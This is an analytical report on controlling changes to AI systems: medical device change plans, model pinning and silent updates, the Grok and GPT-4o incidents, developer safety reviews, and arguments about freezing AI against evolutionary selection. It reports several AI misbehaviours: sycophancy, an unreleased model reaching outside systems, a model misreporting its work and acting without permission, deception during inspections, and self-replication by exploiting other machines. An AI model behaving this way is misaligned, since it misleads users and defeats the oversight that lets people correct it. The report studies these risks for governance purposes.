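Fibresolve, which received FDA authorization in 2024, analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the device's maker, describes an update made under the device's change control plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first when that information is missing.

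| 300 patients, 83 with the disease | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan required the maker to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on each measure, and the update passed easily. The margin was generous, since a 10-point loss would have meant missing about eight more of the 83 patients. Version 2 identified three more patients than version 1, which could be chance, so the test showed that it was not much worse but not that it was better.

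The maker trained version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1, and the test cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. The update therefore provides little evidence of how either version performs on today's patients and scanners, although keeping up with changes in both is one of the main arguments for allowing updates.

Of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). Only 72% of those plans had all four elements the researchers looked for in public documents, including how the maker would notify users, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers could not say what was discouraging makers from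 using the plans.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its maker must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The maker must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change not planned for in the original assessment that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Changes that the maker set in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count, even if the system keeps learning in use.

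*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this advance description must be. A maker might write that it will retrain the model on new scans from named manufacturers and accept a loss of at most 2 points, or only that it may retrain the model to improve accuracy. If authorities accept the vaguer wording, nearly any update could avoid a new assessment.

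Medical devices must also comply with EU device law, under which an update can trigger a separate new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, say that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell static models. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to device law, but the proposal was still before the legislature in August 2026. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

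### Forbidding change in service or approving a range

| | Draft aviation standard | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model learn in service? | No | Possibly, within limits in the plan | Yes, if the maker fixed the changes in advance |
| Who approves a planned update? | The aviation authority, or staff it has delegated | The maker, following the plan | The maker, following its documentation |
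| What happens to an unplanned significant change? | The same approval as any other update | A new submission | A new conformity assessment |
| Status in late 2026 | Draft | In use since 2023 | Not yet in force for medical devices |

These designs overlap. Fibresolve's weights stay fixed while doctors use it, as the aviation standard would require, and the plan only lets the maker replace one locked version with another. The approaches conflict over software that updates itself and over whether a regulator should see each new version before people use it.

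The main objection to forbidding change in service is that a fixed model cannot adapt to new conditions, and every replacement has to wait for approval. Makers of aircraft software already save up changes because approval is expensive, and they would probably do the same with learned models. Fixed models may be less of a problem in aviation than in medicine, because engineers can define the conditions in which an aircraft system may operate and have it warn the crew outside them, while a hospital cannot turn away patients who differ from the training data. The draft standard also excludes flight controls and other systems where a failure would be most dangerous, so it offers no route to approval for a model that lands the aircraft.

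Approving a range of changes in advance works only for changes that someone can foresee. Freyer and colleagues argue that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them, and that the plans do not help with models meant to adapt without a fixed limit. Cautious regulators may also accept only narrow plans, which would leave makers with little more freedom than before.

Plans also put more trust in the maker, who runs the tests, decides whether the update passed and keeps the records. FDA does not intend to review those updates again when the maker next files a submission. Boeing's expansion of MCAS shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on a company's account of a change. Under a plan, though, the maker has to set the pass marks and get FDA to approve them before it knows the results. A maker could still try many updates on the same test patients until one passed by luck. FDA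 could make this harder by requiring new patients for each test, but collecting their data would use up some of the time and money that the plan was supposed to save.

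## How AI developers control changes to deployed models

A US maker of a locked medical model can release a significant change only after FDA has approved the change or a plan that covers it. Companies that sell general-purpose models such as GPT-5 or Claude usually decide for themselves when to change one. Businesses that build products on these models can choose which version to request, but they rely on the model's developer to serve that version and to announce any other changes.

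### What a customer can pin

A program that uses a hosted model puts the model's name in every request. How much stays fixed depends on the kind of name.

| Kind of name | Example | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | gpt-5 | Only the name | The provider can point it at a new version |
| Snapshot | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | The model version, if the provider keeps its promise | Serving software and safety filters, until the provider retires the snapshot |
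| Content hash | A version on the hosting service Replicate | The exact files behind the hash | Anything outside those files |

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, compared what the main providers promise. Anthropic tells customers that its aliases "update over time", and Google says that the auto-updated alias in its cloud service always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has also used undated names for fixed snapshots, so a name without a date is not necessarily an alias. Huang's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that even a pinned snapshot can behave differently over time.

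Developers also retire snapshots. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, about 25 months after releasing it. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, retired its March 2024 snapshot of Command R after about 18 months. Customers who needed more time could use Amazon's cloud, which listed Claude 3 Haiku for another 143 days and served the Cohere model for another 11 months.

Moving a model to another host can change its behavior. Microsoft's cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also round a model's weights to different precisions. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran each model.

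### Linking the tested model to the served one

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. Changing a safety filter can count even if the weights stay the same. They examined nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. One author scored each company on up to 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and the other checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

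The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta's service was open only to selected customers for part of the study.

| What the company does | How many do it |
|---|---|
| Offers model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety test figures | 7 of 9 |
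| Documents a name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behavior of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that its safety tests used | 1 of 9, and only partly |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |

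OpenAI published about forty pages on the safety of GPT-5, with scores for systems it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the document does not specify whether that snapshot produced the scores. Anthropic came closest to linking its published scores to a released snapshot. It said it had tested the final released snapshot of Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

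DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Over 19 months, the company made ten documented releases under that name, about one every two months. It listed the changes in its release notes, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. But the model would still have changed for a customer who never read the notes and never edited their code.

Replicate names each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Someone who records the hash during a test can request the same version later, much as an operator can request a container image by its digest. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that companies could bind their safety tests to the models they serve.

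Their argument is persuasive for a host that runs one package per model. Large providers may run a model on several kinds of chip that need the weights in different formats, so they would have to publish a hash for each format. Customers would still depend on the provider to load the files identified by the hash, unless the server's hardware attested to which files were loaded.

Outsiders could test the models' behavior instead, but six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competitors in ways that might prevent it. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage of the points available to it, explicitly forbids benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports linked the decision partly to benchmarking.

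A low score in this study shows that a company published little, not that it changed its models secretly. The companies may keep careful internal records that the researchers could not see.

### Testing an update before adopting it

Customers can test a model for changes they cannot see. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that each customer write down what its product needs from the model, group the tests by type of risk, and adopt a new version only if it passes every group. For a coding assistant, the rule might be that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, all structured output has the right format, and no code contains a security flaw.

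One test compared seven Claude models on 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times in the ordinary web interface and collecting the answers by hand. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between models, but output changed more on tasks that required JSON, a strict format that other programs read. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could break a program that expected the earlier kind of output, even if the newer model were better on average.

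The researchers also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they think suggests a silent change in Anthropic's systems. This is weak evidence because the difference could easily be chance. A model that makes a particular mistake 20% of the time will get through three to five runs without making it between a third and a half of the time.

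Small tests also can't confirm that a model meets a strict requirement. If a customer demands no security flaws and sees none in 25 independent trials, the true flaw rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how to design a test suite that covers enough behavior.

This method also requires the old version to stay available during testing. If the customer's product uses an alias, the new version may start answering users before testing begins.

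### Grok's prompt, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone made an unauthorized edit that led xAI's Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the edit directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

xAI reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Besides promising stricter checks on prompt edits, it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub for public comment and said it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automatic systems missed. As Engadget notes, xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an episode of censorship in February, three months earlier.

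xAI had a review process but did not enforce it. A server that refused any prompt without a second employee's signature would have enforced it automatically, as a phone's bootloader refuses an unsigned kernel. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders to spot a bad instruction, but they cannot confirm that the servers use the published text.

xAI attributed the antisemitic posts in July to an update that restored discarded instructions, not to a rogue employee. Enforcing review would have prevented them only if reviewers had noticed what the old instructions would do.

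### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company put an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT through its normal review and released it even though some of its own testers had partly noticed a fault.

OpenAI started releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI added instructions to the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

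The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI had run automated tests of skills and behavior, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. The test results were good, and the users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test, because people tend to like being agreed with and may rate a flattering answer highly. A larger trial would have had the same bias and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

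OpenAI also had not announced the update beforehand, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests, announce even small updates, and act on testers' doubts even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination to track progress, and they had not directly blocked releases.

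### What developers now require

OpenAI already had formal limits for the most dangerous capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, it does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. These limits concern severe harm, so a chatbot that flatters users could easily meet them.

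The other large developers have similar arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal councils when a model reaches an alert threshold, and Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that the model would act as its developers intended.

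On September 28 OpenAI went further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind that nuclear power and aviation use. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous. 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

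1. The training team writes the case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors the run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
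4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.
6. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause, and the company publishes what they found.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the idea by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

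News that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra came at about the same time as the training guidelines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done, and that it more often pressed ahead or used outside tools without asking permission.

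This decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode, since poor behavior blocked the release. But comparing a model with its immediate predecessor would not catch small declines that add up over several releases.

### Compared with aircraft software

| In aircraft software | The nearest practice among AI developers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A problem report lists every affected version | The developer publishes an account after a serious fault | The developer chooses which faults to describe |
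| A change impact analysis traces what a change affects | The developer tests the new version against the old one and may write a safety case | Nobody can trace a training change to particular behaviors |
| Someone other than the author checks the work | Another team writes a dissent report | The two are similar, but the guidelines cover only one stage of training |
| A baseline fixes all the files under one part number | The provider offers a snapshot | The name may not cover prompts, filters or serving software |
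| The aviation authority, or staff it has delegated, approves the change | Senior leaders approve it | No outside authority has to agree |
| A mechanic reads the part number from the computer | The interface returns a model name | Customers cannot confirm that the name is accurate |

AI developers come closest to aviation in their use of baselines. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because it still had an earlier version that worked. Airbus also had one when it recalled L104.

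Impact analysis is harder to apply to AI models. An aircraft engineer can list the tests that a change requires, but OpenAI had to guess which of GPT-4o's behaviors might change, and it did not include sycophancy. Impact analysis can also fail in aviation, as it did when Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would respond quickly to MCAS.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest requiring developers to repeat their full evaluation after a large change in a model's capabilities or refusals, update their documents if its answers to a fixed set of prompts drift too far, and log any change to a system prompt, filter, tool or routing rule. The logging requirement would have applied to the edits that made Grok and Claude Code worse. Abraham and Bucknall note that companies might tune their models to the fixed prompts and let behavior drift elsewhere, and that secret or rotating prompts would reduce this risk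 but not remove it.

### What outsiders can check

Since autumn 2026, some outside researchers have had access that customers lack. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share some information, including the designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* also reports that OpenAI ran a pilot with METR, and that METR says OpenAI redacted some of its findings.

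On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four groups' researchers can see material such as intermediate versions of models, source code and training data. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that each group's access is very narrow, that only two seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

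Apollo has six people working on its assessment for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms give readers some protection, but the assessors still depend heavily on what the company shows them, much as the FAA did when Boeing expanded MCAS.

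OpenAI has also proposed that developers agree on shared capability limits and demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' scores to encourage a common standard. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code.

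## Whether the precedents support freezing AI

The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic look for faults in particular models. Hendrycks worries that competition among many AI systems will gradually favor those that spread themselves at people's expense, a problem that could not be found by examining any single model. If he is right, there is a reason to stop unapproved changes even when each one looks harmless.

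### The evolutionary argument

In a hypothetical story by Hendrycks, companies adapt general-purpose agents to their own needs, and some set looser limits than others. One tells its agent not to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with looser limits has more options and usually does better, so rivals copy it, though nobody sets out to build a selfish system.

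Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, which describes how the average of a trait changes between generations:

Δz̄ = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)] / w̄

*z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. E means the average, and w̄ is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov, is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

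Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents skip a step in which they should ask for permission. They finish sooner, so people copy them 10% more often. If the copies are exact, Δ*z* is zero and the covariance alone raises the share of agents that skip the step, from 1% to about 1.1% in one round and to a majority after 49 rounds. If all 1,000 agents had asked for permission, the covariance would have been zero and the share would have stayed at zero.

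Exact copying does not stop selection by itself. It prevents new variants from arising by accident, but it also copies any existing variant perfectly. A freeze must therefore also keep out unapproved variants.

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most mental work) would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly. Institutions built on such AI could then pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The paper describes this as a possibility and does not recommend it.

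Digital error correction makes the claim about preservation plausible. Suppose an operator keeps five copies of a file, and each has an independent 1% chance of being damaged each month. At the end of each month, the operator uses a hash to find the damaged copies and replaces them from an intact one. The chance that all five are damaged in the same month is 1 in 10 billion, so the chance of losing the file within a million years is about 0.12%. This protects the file from accidents, but the operator can still deliberately change all five copies.

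Put together, the case for a freeze has six premises:

1. Selection among AI systems needs variation that later systems inherit.
2. Files that people can fix carry the traits that matter.
3. People can check every copy against the approved files.
4. Someone can keep unapproved versions from running.
5. The people who approve changes can tell good ones from bad.
6. The cost is low enough that developers comply.

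Hendrycks comes closest to proposing this when he recommends regulating AI like aviation, where the FAA approves changes to aircraft.

### Evolution through approved versions

The first premise is close to a definition, but a freeze still allows one kind of inheritance. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits from earlier ones, because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution, in which people or programs select among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. A developer could train each new model on its predecessor's best answers and get every version approved, so the models would evolve without anyone breaking the freeze.

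The freeze would still change who does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls selection under human control domestication. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich accept that an intelligent alien species might well be selfish, since natural selection would probably have produced it. AI systems differ because people choose which ones to copy and can choose docile ones. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees that evolution deserves attention but thinks the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest.

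Selection without human control is still mostly a laboratory subject. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small models that copy themselves and pass variations on to their copies. The first design copied itself too well for the researchers to test whether selection would improve it, so they built a worse copier and let that evolve.

Boudry also argues that a deployed chatbot has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works. That is true of a single conversation, but Hendrycks notes that a product can gain users merely by appearing useful, and developers build on products that sell. The market can therefore reward a misleading trait even if the model has no interests, as users' ratings seem to have rewarded GPT-4o's flattery.

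### Traits outside the weights

Much of what AI systems inherit is text. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry notes that developers already improve system prompts, user prompts and whole models through cycles of variation and selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) evolved prompts using Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights only Anthropic could have changed, so a freeze limited to the weights would have allowed the entire experiment.

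Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters (small sets of added weights) persist and pass to later versions.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Something selects among them, such as benchmark scores or sales.
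- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

They cite an agent that revised its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of such changes and release only signed agent variants that the developer can revoke.

Signing works for prompts, adapters and tools, which change only when somebody edits them. It works poorly for memory, one of the kinds of state that immutable infrastructure moved elsewhere. An operator could clear the memory regularly, as some administrators rebuild servers on a schedule. Suppose the 10 agents that skip the permission step learned the habit and stored it in memory, which their copies inherit. If the operator clears every agent's memory after ten rounds, the share of agents that skip the step will reach about 2.6% and then fall to zero. The agents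 would also lose everything useful they had learned, so operators would be tempted to clear memory less often.

A commenter in *The Control Problem*, an online discussion, objects that error-correcting codes protect stored bits but not what a system does in the world. The objection is sound, because a model's effects may change with new users, tools and instructions even if its weights are perfectly preserved.

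### Checking the copies

The third premise is the best supported of the six because files can be compared by their hashes. Debian's rebuilders and Android phones already do this, and the method works equally well on model weights.

The difficulty is trusting the checker. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* asks what would correct errors in an AI system that controls other AI systems, and what would correct the corrector. It includes the reply that redundancy could make the controller itself immutable. Phone makers end a similar regress with a boot ROM that nobody can change, which also makes its flaws permanent. Debian uses several independent rebuilders, who can still all be wrong if they share a corrupt compiler. Even so, each method is much better than trusting one unexamined machine.

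### Keeping other versions from running

Imperfect enforcement might make AI reproduction harder to control. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, Müller and colleagues compare controls on AI reproduction to antibiotics, which bacteria have evolved to survive. If a control blocks 99% of unapproved copies, the 1% that get through may have some feature that helped them. If their copies inherit it, the same control will block far fewer of the next generation. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which includes one of the authors' institutes, they conclude that human control of AI reproduction must be centralized, absolute and complete.

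The history of jailbreaking suggests that a lock is unlikely to meet that standard when the device's owner wants to break it. But a jailbroken phone does not make more jailbroken phones, so the antibiotic comparison applies only to systems that can copy themselves, as some AI systems can. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting or copied themselves by exploiting flaws in other machines. The paper accepts that evolution did not produce these abilities.

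A freeze would not necessarily stop this kind of copying, because a model that copied itself exactly onto a stolen server would still have the approved hash. Preventing that requires rules about where a model may run and what it may do, such as Rana and Singh's ban on agents acquiring cloud resources by themselves. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he thinks current systems are fully domesticated.

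### Telling good changes from bad

If a freeze replaces uncontrolled selection with breeding, its value depends on how well people choose which changes to approve. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behavior, which limits how well they can detect rare catastrophic failures. They add that more useful systems tend to be harder to control, so approvers will face pressure to accept some loss of control in exchange for a better product.

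Boudry replies that dog breeders selected for outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This suggests that breeding can produce tame animals, but many pedigree dogs also have inherited diseases that nobody selected for. Dogs also do not try to pass inspections, as a deceptive AI system might. Hendrycks compares such a system to Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road. Stricter behavioral tests might not help, because a capable system could recognize them and behave well until they ended.

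Even good approvers will let some faults through. If 5% of proposed versions contain a serious hidden fault, and the tests catch 90% of those while passing every sound version, about 0.5% of approved versions will be faulty. At that rate, a developer that releases 20 versions a year has a 10% chance of releasing at least one faulty version, while one that releases two has a 1% chance. Fewer releases would reduce the risk only if each contained about as many changes as before. Aircraft makers respond to slow approval by bundling changes, which cancels some of the benefit.

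Approval does at least require someone to look at a change before it reaches everyone. This premise is the weakest of the six for learned models, because a poor test can undermine the freeze even if every hash matches.

### Whether developers would comply

Hashing and signing take little compute. Reproducible training takes much more, as Gensyn found, but a freeze doesn't require it unless outsiders need to confirm how the developer made the weights. The biggest drawback of a freeze is likely to be the improvements that a developer delays or gives up while its rivals continue.

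Hendrycks explains why rivals might refuse to wait. In one of his examples, military leaders are certain they will be defeated unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and they think doing so carries a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons. They may reasonably accept that risk, although everyone would be safer if both sides held back. A company that expects to lose its customers if it waits faces a milder version of the same choice.

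Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing protection against serious or irreversible harm. The group wants policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because experts disagree about the danger. Boudry answers that refusing a technology also causes harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might be an exception.

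The software precedents support Boudry on a narrower point. A frozen system keeps its known security flaws until someone approves a repair, so delay is a drawback even for people who care only about safety. On the other side, Hendrycks cites a 95% fall in US commercial aviation deaths over 20 years under FAA oversight. Change control is only one possible cause of that fall, but aviation shows that a large industry can operate under a strict approval system. Airlines and manufacturers accept the cost partly because the law binds their competitors too. Without a similar rule for AI, the premise about cost probably fails for the most competitive developers.

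### Who holds the files

The older practices affected very different kinds of people, and this matters more to a freeze than the strength of the cryptography.

| Who holds the copy | What the holder wants | What keeps the copy unchanged | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud operator or Debian | Copies that match | The holder's own checks | A developer running a model on its own servers |
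| An airline | To keep flying, which the law allows only with approved software | Part numbers, inspections and the threat of grounding | A hospital using a locked medical model |
| A console owner who wants to run other software | Change | Locks that the maker built into the hardware | Anyone with downloaded weights |

Developers want the servers that run the same version of a model to match, because differences cause faults that are hard to trace. Immutable infrastructure suits this purpose well. But developers also want to replace that version often, and a cloud operator can swap every server in an afternoon. Preventing unapproved successors would require approval from somebody other than the developer, for example through a second signature that the servers require before they load new weights.

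Airlines completed the A320 recall within days because regulators had forbidden them to fly the affected aircraft. A hospital with a locked medical model is in a similar position, since the maker is accountable to the FDA for significant changes. A business that uses a hosted general-purpose model usually has only the developer's promise to rely on.

People who download a model's weights can retrain them. A game console can block altered software because its maker designed the chip to run only signed software, but an ordinary computer will run any weights file its owner chooses. The developer's signature would reveal the alteration only to someone who checked it. Hendrycks expects individuals, companies and armed forces to want their own specialized versions, which would give many holders of the weights a reason to change them.

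Variation, inheritance and different rates of copying are therefore hardest to control in downloaded models. Boudry could fairly reply that people still choose which versions to copy, so this is breeding by thousands of breeders and not evolution in the wild. But those breeders have different aims, and nobody has to approve each new version. The only effective point of control for these models is the decision to publish the weights, which a developer cannot reverse once other people have copies.

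### When the approved version is faulty

Freezing an AI system preserves any flaws its approvers missed, and identical copies can all fail together, as computers did when they received CrowdStrike's faulty rules. Hendrycks himself lists the benefits of variation, noting that farmers plant different seeds so that one disease can't destroy a whole field.

Suppose ten hospitals use AI systems, and each version of the software has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If all ten use the same version, there is a 1% chance that they all have a fault. If each uses a different version and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten have a fault is negligible, but the chance that at least one does rises to 9.6%. The expected number of hospitals with a fault is the same in both cases.

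Ten versions are safer if patients can go to another hospital when one system fails, but one version is safer if a single faulty system could cause a catastrophe, because there are fewer chances for that to happen and the approvers can concentrate on one file. Models trained on similar data with similar methods would share many faults, so ten versions would give less protection than this calculation suggests.

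Uniformity also makes a fault easier to find and remove. When every user has the same version, their complaints concern the same system, whereas overlapping changes confused the users of Claude Code. Uniformity helped make the A320 recall quick, as did the earlier approved version that Airbus had ready.

An AI developer would also have to keep earlier versions working and test them with current prompts and data. Knight Capital, for example, made its losses worse by restoring an earlier program that misread its new orders. An earlier model may have the same fault as the current one, since developers often train several versions from one starting point. The rules should let someone shut down a faulty version faster than a new one can get approval. If users can only keep the faulty version or wait for a slow approval process, they may wait years for a correction, as airlines are doing with the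 737 MAX's flight management software.

The future that Finnveden and colleagues describe lacks this remedy. If people approved a mistaken set of values and built institutions to preserve it, error correction would undo later improvements as if they were damage. EASA could order the faulty version removed from the A320 because its authority did not depend on that software. If an AI system enforced its own freeze, the people who discovered the mistake might have no independent authority to correct it.
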